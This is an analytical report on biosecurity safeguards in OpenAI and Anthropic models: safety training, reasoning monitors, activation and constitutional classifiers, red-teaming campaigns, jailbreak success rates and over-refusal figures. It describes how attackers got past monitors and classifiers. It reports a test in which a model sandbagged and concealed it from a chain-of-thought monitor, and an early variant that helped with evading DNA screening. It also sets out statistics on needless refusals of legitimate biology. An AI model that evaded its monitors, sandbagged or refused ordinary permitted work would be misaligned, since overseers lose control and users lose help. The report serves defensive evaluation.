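Suppose a student asks how manufacturers make vaccines. This question is low-risk, so the model can explain that some vaccines contain weakened or killed viruses, that others contain a single protein or genetic instructions for one, and that manufacturers purify and test each batch. If the student then asks for detailed laboratory steps for growing and altering a live virus for a vaccine, the request falls in the high-risk class. The model should explain the purpose of each stage and the training and approvals the work requires, but leave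 out quantities, conditions and remedies for failed steps. If the user wants help turning the work into a weapon, the model should refuse altogether.

The student's first two questions had the same purpose and differed only in their level of detail. OpenAI explicitly includes work on vaccines and medicines in its definition of the high-risk class, so it deliberately denies the general public some help that a real vaccine laboratory would want.

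### Teaching a model to consult the rules

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, and OpenAI trains them to use it to work through the relevant policy. OpenAI used this method, called deliberative alignment, for o1 and o3 before GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The researchers first add to a prompt the written policy for its subject and an instruction to consult it. A reasoning model then produces a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, judges the answers and discards examples with unsafe ones. Finally, the researchers remove the policy from the prompt and train the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it.

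This works only when the model detects that a rule applies. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two versions of a technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance, both asking for the same information. The first sounded like an engineering exercise, and o3 worked through the circuit and answered in full. Given the second, blunter version, o3 recalled the policy on weapons and refused.

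### From refusal to safe completion

OpenAI had trained o3 to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. This works well enough for openly malicious requests but poorly for biology, where most high-risk questions are dual-use and their wording seldom reveals the user's intent. Depending on how strict the training is, the model either turns away students and researchers or gives dangerous detail to anyone whose request sounds harmless.

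Safe completion, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the answer instead. The model first learns three ways to respond: answer fully, give a general answer that stays within the policy, or decline with a reason and a safer alternative. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and receives a reward for each. One grader scores the answer's safety, *s*, and another its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

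*r* = *h* × *s*

The following scores for the request for detailed vaccine steps are invented for illustration. A complete protocol might earn 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might earn 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A general account of the stages, with advice on where to get proper training, might earn 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the general account. Indirect help also counts towards the helpfulness score, so a refusal that gives reasons and offers something useful earns a higher reward than a bare one.

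The formula allows helpfulness to outweigh some loss of safety, because the safety score can take intermediate values for borderline or minor breaches. An answer that scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety would receive a reward of 0.7, higher than the cautious answer's. Which answer scores higher therefore depends heavily on how much the safety grader deducts for partial detail. The graders also receive only the prompt and the final answer, so the reward does not reflect what a user has already collected in other conversations.

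OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. Under the old version, the model refused if a prompt sought advice for wrongdoing or came too close to doing so. Under the new version, the decision depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. Stated intent still matters. Someone who announces a plan to hurt people should be refused even information that is general enough to give anyone else.

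To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On 620 biological prompts, some of them harmless questions that sounded dangerous, the safe-completion version was as safe as the refusal version and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, but those two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence of the method's effect. On a broader set of about 9,000 prompts, more than half of them about illicit activity, the method also made answers to dual-use questions safer.

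GPT-5's unsafe biology answers were also less harmful than o3's. An AI grader rated 14.7% of them as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This matters because OpenAI expects this layer to fail sometimes, and an unsafe answer with little usable detail does less damage if the next layer misses it.

Human testers saw a smaller difference. OpenAI asked people who held or were working towards doctorates to try to get help with weapons from both models and compare the results. They judged GPT-5 safer in 60% of comparisons, plus or minus about seven percentage points. A prototype of the monitoring system was running during these tests, which may have hidden some of the difference between the models themselves.

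### What the 2025 scores measure

OpenAI tests this layer on two sets of difficult prompts. The first comes from experienced red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who tried to get weaponization help or actionable dual-use detail. The second is a heavily filtered set of borderline and high-risk prompts that resemble real traffic. OpenAI tests the model without its other safeguards and reports the share of safe replies, whether the model refused or kept its answer general.

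| Model | Red teamers' prompts | Production-like prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT agent | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | 0.936 | 0.968 |

ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the red teamers' prompts and 3.1% of the production-like ones, compared with 22.1% and 9.5% for o4-mini, an older model that OpenAI did not treat as High in biology. OpenAI leaves the remaining failures to its other layers. It chose both sets of prompts for their difficulty, so these are not failure rates for everyday use.

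GPT-5 thinking scored higher than ChatGPT agent on the first set and slightly lower on the second, and the smaller version of GPT-5 thinking scored higher than both on the first set and higher than GPT-5 thinking on the second. OpenAI published these scores without sample sizes or error margins, so differences of a point or two mean little. The move to safe completion had no clear effect on scores on the production-like set.

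The average score of 0.879 also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The 12.1% failure rate could come from scattered phrasings that each worked once or from a single universal jailbreak.

Anthropic gives no equivalent figure for Claude Opus 4. It counts refusal training as part of its older ASL-2 baseline and does not separately estimate how much the training contributes to the ASL-3 result. Its argument for ASL-3 depends mainly on the classifiers it added to that baseline.

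### The 2026 models, with and without an attacker

OpenAI has since changed its tests, so newer scores are not comparable with those from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates severe, dual-use and benign biology requests. It also reports how well the models resist prompts that other AI models wrote to break them. Both kinds of test leave out the monitors and other outer safeguards.

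| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe requests: safe replies | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual-use requests: safe replies | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign requests: no needless refusal | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Attack prompts, high-risk biology: resisted | 0.115 | 0.058 | 0.973 |
| Attack prompts, severe biology: resisted | 0.121 | 0.103 | 0.982 |

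GPT-5.6 Sol answered 94% of severe requests safely but resisted only 10% of the attack prompts on severe biology. The 10% figure looks worse than the model's record in everyday use would, because the attackers were told to break earlier GPT models and OpenAI expected those models to do badly. Even so, a good score on one set of difficult requests is little evidence of how a model will respond when an attacker has worked on the wording.

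GPT-6 Astra did far better after OpenAI trained it against such attacks. Half of the test prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Astra scored 0.973 overall, so it must have resisted about 95% or more of that half, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of known tricks. But the prompts were aimed at older models, and an attacker who can study Astra's replies and adjust would probably do better. In OpenAI's tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, Astra did better than earlier models but was not immune.

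OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary in high-risk settings, where the model keeps its answers general on a wider range of dual-use questions. Astra scored 0.977 against that boundary. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce the chance that both fail on the same request.

Safety training can also get worse from one version to the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an early variant of OpenAI's next flagship with the outer biological classifiers switched off. The variant rarely refused test requests for help with evading DNA screening, which OpenAI classifies as weaponization. Earlier models tested in the same way, including GPT-6 Astra, had not behaved like this. SecureBio reported preliminary findings four days after receiving access, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused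 every request on the test.

Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Defence in depth worked as intended, but a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed the fault. Only testing the model without the other safeguards can show whether its safety training is effective.

### Refusing legitimate biology

A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so these scores mean little without a measure of over-refusal. During the red teaming of ChatGPT agent, testers made 179 submissions and marked 25 of them as cases where the model was needlessly cautious in a safe conversation. These figures don't show how often the model over-refuses, because the testers' main task was to find unsafe answers. Early versions of the monitors were also active, and they, rather than the model's training, may have caused some of the 25 cases.

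The 2026 figures are more useful. GPT-6 Astra needlessly refused 2.2% of benign biology requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In biology, the model became safer partly by refusing more harmless questions, a regression that OpenAI's full system card acknowledges and calls slight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as better both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals, which may be true across all subjects taken together. SecureBio found the same trend in biology with a test called BioTIER, run with safeguards in place. GPT-5.6 Sol let through 99% of benign requests, and Astra 95.3%.

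These figures probably understate the burden on biologists, because they count only mistakes on questions that the policy classifies as harmless. When the model withholds detailed steps from a real vaccine researcher, it is following the policy, so the test records the reply as safe.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. On 60 questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in the creation of biological threats, Astra scored 63.3%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and overly general answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking and two of its predecessors also scored above the baseline with refusals counted as correct and below it without them. A model's true score lies somewhere between the two figures, and the range widens as safety training gets stricter.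 OpenAI therefore uses a helpful-only version in its tests for Critical capability, the level above High, in areas where it has trained its models to refuse.

### Where the policy itself is unclear

Even a model that follows its policy exactly can give an answer that some biosecurity experts would have withheld, because experts disagree about where dual-use biology becomes dangerous. OpenAI listed such grey areas among the remaining risks of ChatGPT agent and accepted that some high-risk content might get through. It considered the risk small enough because its policy leans towards caution, so the model is more likely to refuse a safe request than to answer a dangerous one.

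Sixteen red-teaming submissions scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk on scoring guides based on its own threat model. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the gap or decided after manual review that its policy allowed the content, but it did not say how many submissions fell into each group. For those in the second group, the scoring guides and the policy led to different judgments of the same conversation.

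Standards differ even more between organisations. In SecureBio's BioTIER test, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra without its outer safeguards answered 97% of dual-use requests and 99.8% of severe ones safely. The outer safeguards should have raised SecureBio's figure, so the gap probably reflects differences in what each organisation considers too risky to answer and what it counts as a safe reply. BioTIER counts a reply as a refusal if it does not substantively answer the question, so a general but informative answer, which safe completion is designed to produce, can fail SecureBio's test and pass OpenAI's. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the replies it did not count as refusals varied substantially in risk.

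## Monitors that reason about each exchange

Without its outer safeguards, ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to about one in eight of the red teamers' prompts. OpenAI's next layer, a reasoning monitor, is meant to keep such answers from the user. The monitor is a second language model that reasons about an exchange and determines whether the reply may be shown. Because it is separate from the model that writes the answer, a prompt that defeats the first model's training does not automatically defeat the monitor.

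A reasoning monitor can use the rest of the exchange to distinguish a general account of vaccine production from a working protocol, whereas a keyword filter treats every mention of growing a virus alike. The drawback is that the monitor needs more computation, because it has to write out a chain of thought before it reaches a verdict.

### The first version, for o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI published its system card for o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. It had judged both models below its High threshold, so its policy did not require a formal report on safeguards. It still deployed a monitor for biological and chemical risk, similar to one it already used for image generation in GPT-4o.

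In a campaign of about 1,000 hours, red teamers testing for biological risk flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI tested the monitor by simulating its blocking rules on these conversations. The rules missed four, for a recall of 98.7%.

This result is good but narrow. With only four misses, the true recall on conversations like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 97% to 99.6%. The test contained only conversations that red teamers had flagged as unsafe, so it did not measure false alarms, and a monitor that blocked every conversation about biology would have scored 100%.

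The bigger limitation is that the blocking was simulated. A real user can rephrase a blocked question and try again, and the test did not count such retries. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting past the monitor, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. The true odds could be better or worse for the attacker, who learns from each block but also leaves a trail of blocked requests. OpenAI acknowledged the gap and relied on additional human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt.

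### Two tiers for ChatGPT agent

By July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had put a cheaper check in front of the reasoning monitor. The system works in three steps:

1. A fast topical classifier determines whether the content concerns biology. If it does not, the reasoning monitor never sees it.
2. If it does, the reasoning monitor determines which class of OpenAI's taxonomy the content belongs to, if any: weaponization, high-risk dual-use biology or low-risk dual-use biology.
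3. The class determines whether the user may see the reply.

In each turn of a conversation, these checks run on the user's message, the agent's calls to external tools and the final output. OpenAI applies them to all of the agent's traffic.

If a student asks for detailed laboratory steps for altering a live vaccine virus, the topical classifier should detect the subject and pass the exchange to the monitor. If safety training has worked, the agent's answer describes the stages only in general terms, and the monitor should class it as low-risk and let it through. If the training has failed and the answer contains a usable protocol, the monitor should class it as high-risk and block it.

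The first tier saves much computation because most people do not use ChatGPT for biology. If 50,000 of a million exchanges concerned biology, the classifier would pass on 48,000 of them at the error rates OpenAI measured, along with about 17,000 exchanges on other subjects. The second monitor, which uses more computation, would then examine about 65,000 exchanges instead of a million. The actual saving depends on the share of biology in ChatGPT's traffic, which OpenAI has not published.

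### Scores for each tier

OpenAI tested the two tiers on very different material.

| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tell biology from other subjects | Tell weaponization and high-risk dual-use content from other biology |
| Test material | Prompts and replies representative of real traffic | Deliberately difficult prompts and replies |
| Source of the correct answers | Synthetic labels | Biology experts, who cross-checked their standards |
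| Recall | 0.960 | 0.838 |
| Precision | 0.737 | 0.647 |
| F1 score | 0.834 | 0.730 |

Missing biological content is the more serious error in the first tier, because content the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning monitor. If the classifier instead mistakes a cookery question for biology, the monitor uses some computation on it and should then clear it. OpenAI therefore chose a cut-off that would catch at least 95% of biological content and accepted that about a quarter of what the classifier passed on would concern other subjects.

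The system blocks a harmful reply only if both tiers flag it, so an attacker needs to get past only one. The tiers therefore do not back each other up as safety training and monitoring do. If both scores held for the same material and the errors were independent, the pair would catch about 80% of harmful replies. This is not an estimate of real performance, because the monitor's score comes from unusually hard cases and the classifier's from ordinary traffic. Few people in ordinary traffic try to hide what they are asking about, so the classifier's score gives little idea of how often it would recognise deliberately disguised biology.

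OpenAI also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both tiers but does not define the term. It probably refers to how dependably the software runs rather than how often its verdicts are right.

### Why 98.7% and 83.8% cannot be compared

OpenAI changed the test for its monitor between April and July, so the fall in recall from 98.7% to 83.8% does not show that the monitor got worse.

The April test used conversations that red teamers had flagged while attacking the model. For the July test, OpenAI deliberately collected cases that were hard for the monitor. Some were borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual-use biology, where even experts may disagree. Others were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so that version would by definition have scored zero on them. If these jailbreaks had made up 30% of the harmful items, the earlier version's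 recall could not have exceeded 70%. A recall of 83.8% on the July set is therefore compatible with a large improvement in the monitor.

The two tests also counted different things. The April test counted whole conversations, and OpenAI did not explain whether one blocked message was enough for a conversation to count as caught. In the July test, the monitor classified individual prompts and replies, and biology experts decided the correct classifications. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of both versions of the monitor on the same material, which is the only way to show which was better.

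The July test was the more informative of the two. It included harmless items, so it could measure precision, and it concentrated on known weaknesses. But it used a fixed set of examples and did not simulate an attacker who responds to each block.

### How many harmless exchanges does the monitor block?

A precision of 0.647 means that about 35% of the items the monitor flagged were harmless. The share of all harmless items that it flagged is a different figure. To work that out, a reader would also need to know what share of the test set was harmful, which OpenAI did not publish.

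If the set contained 1,000 items and half were harmful, a monitor with a recall of 0.838 would flag 419 of the 500 harmful items. With a precision of 0.647, those 419 would be 64.7% of its flags, so it would flag about 648 items in total. The other 229 would be harmless items, about 46% of the 500 harmless items in the set.

The answer changes a great deal with the assumed share:

| Harmful share of the test set | Harmless items the monitor flagged |
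|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 60% | 69% |

The share of harmful items cannot have been above about 69%, because the published scores would then require more false alarms than there were harmless items. Below that limit, the two scores could come from either a fairly precise monitor or one that blocks most harmless borderline questions.

None of these rates would carry over to everyday use, even if OpenAI had published the share. Most of the harmless test items were probably close calls, while most everyday biology questions are about homework, health or routine research. If ten out of 100,000 biological exchanges in a day were harmful, a monitor that wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless ones would block about 46,000 of them, making ChatGPT close to useless for biology. If it wrongly flagged 1%, it would block about 1,000 harmless exchanges to stop eight or nine harmful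 ones. The real rate must be far below 46%, but the 2025 scores do not show whether it is nearer 1% or 0.01%.

OpenAI tuned both tiers for high recall and warned that they would sometimes block safe uses of the product. This may well be the right choice when a miss could contribute to a catastrophe, but a biologist deciding whether to rely on the product would want to know how often the monitor interrupts ordinary work. OpenAI could publish the share of biological exchanges that the system blocks in a typical week, which would give a useful upper limit on these interruptions without revealing anything to attackers.

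### Failures that OpenAI expected

OpenAI's list of remaining risks for ChatGPT agent includes two that come from the way the monitor works. The first is that disallowed information could appear briefly in the progress display or reasoning summaries that the user sees while the agent is working, even if the monitor then blocks the final answer. OpenAI believed that such glimpses would seldom be detailed enough to be dangerous, but published no test of this. Because a user can record the screen, how much the summaries leave out matters more than how briefly they appear.

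The second risk is that someone might collect harmful knowledge in small pieces, by asking for slightly more detail each time or combining harmless answers from several sessions. A monitor that classifies one reply at a time is poorly suited to detecting this. The novice test that OpenAI cited as reassurance used hour-long quizzes, so it is weak evidence about someone who spreads questions over weeks. Detecting such a pattern depends mainly on the later review of accounts.

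The monitor also uses the same taxonomy as safety training. If OpenAI's policy classes a piece of dangerous information as low-risk, both layers will let it through.

### The same monitor for GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it used the same classifier and monitor models as for ChatGPT agent. It reprinted their July scores without testing them further. The system covered all traffic to the two larger reasoning models, GPT-5 thinking (including its "pro" setting) and GPT-5 thinking-mini. OpenAI did not treat the fast model that answers most ChatGPT questions as High, and its statement of coverage does not mention that model.

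Reusing a monitor is reasonable, but its old scores may not apply to a new model. GPT-5's training in safe completion probably produces more replies near the boundary between general and actionable detail, which are the hardest for a monitor to classify, and the July scores could not reflect this change.

Red teaming provided some indirect evidence. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to look for jailbreaks through the API, the interface that lets other companies build GPT-5 into their own products. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks, and OpenAI considered three specific and actionable enough to be useful to a weapons developer. OpenAI said the monitor would have blocked all three. However, a prototype of the monitoring system was already running during the tests, and OpenAI did not explain how the testers had obtained this material despite it.

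Participants on Gray Swan's red-teaming platform supplied a larger sample. OpenAI sorted their successful attempts into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. It concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two were not harmful. As with o3, OpenAI was assessing what the monitor would have done to attacks that people had already written. The same campaign also produced a rare figure for live blocking. The system stopped attackers once every four messages on average, which would be very disruptive for an attacker who needs dozens of useful answers. However, the UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card.

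For the API, OpenAI also had to decide when the check should happen. It may hold back replies to users it has already flagged until the monitor has finished. In other cases, it may run the monitor while the model is still writing and cut the reply off if something harmful appears. This is faster but less safe, because the user may already have received part of the answer.

The list of remaining risks for GPT-5 no longer includes disallowed content in visible reasoning or agent activity. OpenAI did not say whether it had fixed the problem or no longer considered it worth listing.

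### Checks inside the model, from 2026

The published design then changed little until July 2026. In March, OpenAI referred readers to the GPT-5 card for a description of GPT-5.4 Thinking's biological safeguards. The July change came with a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three as High in biology and adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities.

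For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added a new kind of check called an activation classifier, which it kept for GPT-6 Astra in September. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each piece of text. The classifier looks for patterns in them that suggest the model is about to write something harmful. According to OpenAI, when the classifier finds such a pattern, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines the content. If that check confirms the content is harmful, the system blocks the rest of the reply, and otherwise the reply resumes. OpenAI uses this process for higher-risk cases and sends worrying conversations on to its reasoning monitor.

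This should reduce the problem of partial answers, because the pause can come before the harmful text reaches the user. It should also add little computation, since the model has to produce the activations anyway. But the patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers again for each one, whereas it reused the older monitor unchanged for GPT-5.

OpenAI still runs two tiers on all of Astra's conversations, but it has changed both. The first now combines an updated version of the older classifier with topical classifiers that use activations, and passes content to the second tier if any of them flags it. An attacker therefore has to get past several classifiers instead of one, but more harmless material will also reach the second tier. That tier is a specially trained "safety reasoner", similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that OpenAI released for classifying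 text according to a written policy.

What the monitor blocks has also changed. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used the same taxonomy to train the model and to run the monitor. For Astra, the monitor also blocks some dual-use help that the model's own training allows, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. Vetted laboratories can apply for access to some of this help. For everyone else, the monitor is the only real-time safeguard against requests for such help, because the model has not been trained to decline them. If the monitor misses one, the only remaining safeguard is the later review of accounts.

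OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well as GPT-5.5's in offline tests. The tests used borderline cases from real traffic, conversations chosen by the company's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not yet appeared in use. OpenAI now also scores the tiers together, which is more useful than scoring them separately because a harmful reply must pass through both. Because the test material is new, the results cannot be compared directly with the figures from July 2025.

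An outside benchmark suggests that the whole system could still improve. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* notes that the best models on its BioTIER test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts by combining trained refusals with outer safeguards. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra reached that level. The shortfall does not directly measure what the monitor missed, because SecureBio and OpenAI differ on which prompts should be refused.

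### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought can give a monitor information that the reply alone does not. The research group FAR.AI, which tested ChatGPT agent, considered access to this reasoning an advantage because it shows how the model interpreted the request. FAR.AI also warned that relying so heavily on monitoring created a potential single point of failure.

The advantage depends on the chain of thought being an accurate record of the model's reasoning, and newer models have more control over what they write there. In tests added to the o3 card in April 2026, OpenAI found that o3 followed instructions about the form of its reasoning only about 1% of the time when the reasoning was long. According to OpenAI's Astra card, the UK AI Security Institute ran a separate test on the 2026 models, in which GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 48% of samples and Astra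 in 93%, although this control still weakened considerably over longer reasoning.

OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The experiment concerned a model that conceals its abilities, which OpenAI watches for with a separate system, and not a user who wants help with a weapon. A misuse monitor can also check the final answer, where dangerous instructions have to appear for an attacker to use them. Even so, the results are a reason to test biological monitors without the chain of thought, to find out how much of their recall depends on it.

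## Constitutional classifiers on inputs and outputs

OpenAI's monitor writes out its reasoning about an exchange before it gives a verdict. To monitor exchanges with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used constitutional classifiers, language models that it fine-tuned only to score text for harmfulness. One classifier checks what the user sends. Another checks the reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through. The classifiers are named after the constitution, a written list of rules that Anthropic uses to generate their training examples. Anthropic calls them central to its ASL-3 safeguards.

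### From written rules to a working classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method but omits some details for security. The constitution lists categories of content in ordinary English. In the paper's chemistry example, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content includes methods for purifying restricted chemicals. For Opus 4, Anthropic used three groups: prohibited uses, uses that may be legitimate but are relevant to its threat models, and clearly permissible uses. The permitted categories matter because a classifier trained on too little harmless science blocks too much of it.

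The researchers then build the classifiers in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model writes questions in every category, followed by harmful and harmless replies. Another model filters out any refusals.
2. The researchers use language models to translate and paraphrase these examples and to rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also devises new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.
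3. They add harmless material collected from contractors, which helps to keep down false alarms.
4. They fine-tune one language model to judge inputs and another to judge outputs.

Because the examples are synthetic, the company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for real attacks. But synthetic text may not resemble what people write. Anthropic had this problem when filtering pretraining data, where one filter scored very well on synthetic documents but failed to reduce harmful knowledge.

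The input classifier judges the whole prompt. It also learns to block prompts that try to disguise the coming reply from the output classifier. The output classifier has a harder task, because it has to judge a reply that is still unfinished. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. For a reply of *T* tokens, the quantity that training minimises is:

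loss = λ × (next-token error) + sum of (harm-prediction error after token *t*), for *t* = 1 to *T*

The first term trains the classifier to keep predicting text, and λ sets the weight of that term. The second term penalises wrong estimates at every point in the reply. During training, the researchers gradually replace the current estimate with the highest estimate so far in the reply. This matches how the deployed system works, because once the score crosses the blocking threshold, the reply stops for good, even if the next sentence would have been harmless.

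Suppose the student who asked about vaccines now asks for detailed steps for altering a live virus, and Claude's safety training fails. To use invented numbers, the output classifier might score the reply 0.05 during the introduction, 0.3 when it turns to methods and 0.8 at the first usable detail. With a threshold of 0.5, the reply would stop there, and the student would see little more than the introduction.

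For a later version of their system, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false alarms. The system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, than an unguarded model, and at most five points more of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. It could also refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single questions. A stricter threshold would have stopped more attacks but refused more harmless requests.

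### The prototype and its red teamers

The two best-known sets of results in the paper come from different systems, which are easy to confuse.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Subject of the rules | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | Invited red teamers | Synthetic jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | 4.4% of attacks succeeded, against 86% without classifiers |
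| Ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Added compute | High | 23.7% |

To test the prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten CBRN questions, for up to $15,000 per report. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), but caution that this figure relies on self-reported hours and may be too high.

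None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answers. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When the researchers required the full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the target was a single jailbreak for every question, since one that worked on only some of them would still reveal worrying gaps. The results support him, because even the most resistant question was answered to the half-detail standard in four reports, so someone with all the reports could have pieced together answers to all ten. And if a universal jailbreak is one that works on most questions in a domain, the jailbreaks in the nine best reports met or nearly met that definition. Sharma and colleagues reply that the highest-scoring attackers mostly exploited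 the grading, and that many of their answers were much less useful than the scores suggest. This is plausible, but if so, the scoring was too crude to show how much useful help got through.

The prototype refused 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is a more serious limitation. No company could sell such a product, and refusing nearly half of all traffic makes it much easier to stop attacks.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the red teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The helpful-only rate was so low probably because the red teamers had altered the questions so much that even the helpful-only model often gave no harmful answer.

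One report seemed at first to contain a true universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The error was in the system around the classifier, so developers need to test the finished product as well as its parts.

### A public challenge on chemical weapons

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a similar test to the public for a week, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. No one passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

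Anthropic later counted 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, so the four winners were about 1.2% of them. Each winner needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. All four obtained detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic judged only one winner's jailbreak to be universal. It considered another borderline and the other two not universal.

Someone planning a weapon over several months could spare fifty hours, which is little more than a week of full-time work. But the challenge made the work easier than it would be in practice. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real novice could find out only by trying the instructions in a laboratory. The winners relied heavily on the grader, needing at least 40 rounds of feedback for the sixth question. Even after they had seven answers, the last one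 took at least three more hours. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against a new attack.

A more worrying possibility is that one skilled person does the 50 hours of work and publishes the result. Others could then use it without repeating that work until the company closes the gap.

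Anthropic adds that the successful attacks produced worse answers than a helpful-only model. On seven of the eight questions, the jailbroken answers earned between 59% and 75% of the helpful-only model's points, and on the other they scored slightly higher. Anthropic says much of the gap likely arose because participants moved on as soon as they had a passing answer. The scores therefore reflect how much detail people needed to win, and attackers with a reason to continue might have got more.

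### Tests before the release of Claude Opus 4

For Opus 4, Anthropic built new classifiers and ran automated tests on the release candidate. It counted a case as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the prompt or the reply.

| Test material | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, the public test of dual-use knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on practical laboratory problems | 72.3% |
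| Internal uplift trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
| Attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had drawn out harmful detail | 98.3% (earlier system: 93.1%) |

The first two figures should be below 100%. Both tests leave out the most hazardous material so that the questions could be shared with other researchers, and a virologist might reasonably ask many of the questions that remain. A classifier that blocked all of them would be useless to virologists. Blocking 64.6% of WMDP already suggests that much legitimate science is close to what the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic did not say how many of the questions its classifiers should have blocked, so readers can't tell whether 64.6% is too low or too high.

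The 100% figure is closer to the real concern because the material came from an exercise in planning an attack. Anthropic did not state how many prompts the material included.

A block rate of 99.7% on the 10,000 altered prompts means that about 30 got through. As with OpenAI's refusal scores, the average does not show whether these failures were scattered or came from a universal jailbreak. A single technique that worked on all 25 questions would produce only 25 failures. Anthropic also removed alterations that were too complex for a helpful-only model to answer, which is sensible because a prompt that the model cannot answer does no harm. But it generated the replies for the robustness tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a stronger model such as Opus 4 might have been able to answer some of the discarded prompts.

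The new system caught 98.3% of the attacks, up from 93.1% for the old one, so it missed about a quarter as many. But people wrote these attacks against an early version of the classifiers and did not adapt them to the new system.

### Do the prototype's results carry over?

The studies with human attackers tested systems that Anthropic never released. The public challenge concerned chemistry, while the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic warned that the production classifiers were smaller and tuned for fewer false positives, and that they were not guaranteed to be as robust as the ones tested. It added that answers to some questions are much easier to extract than others, and that attackers had little experience with such classifiers in early 2025 and would improve with experience.

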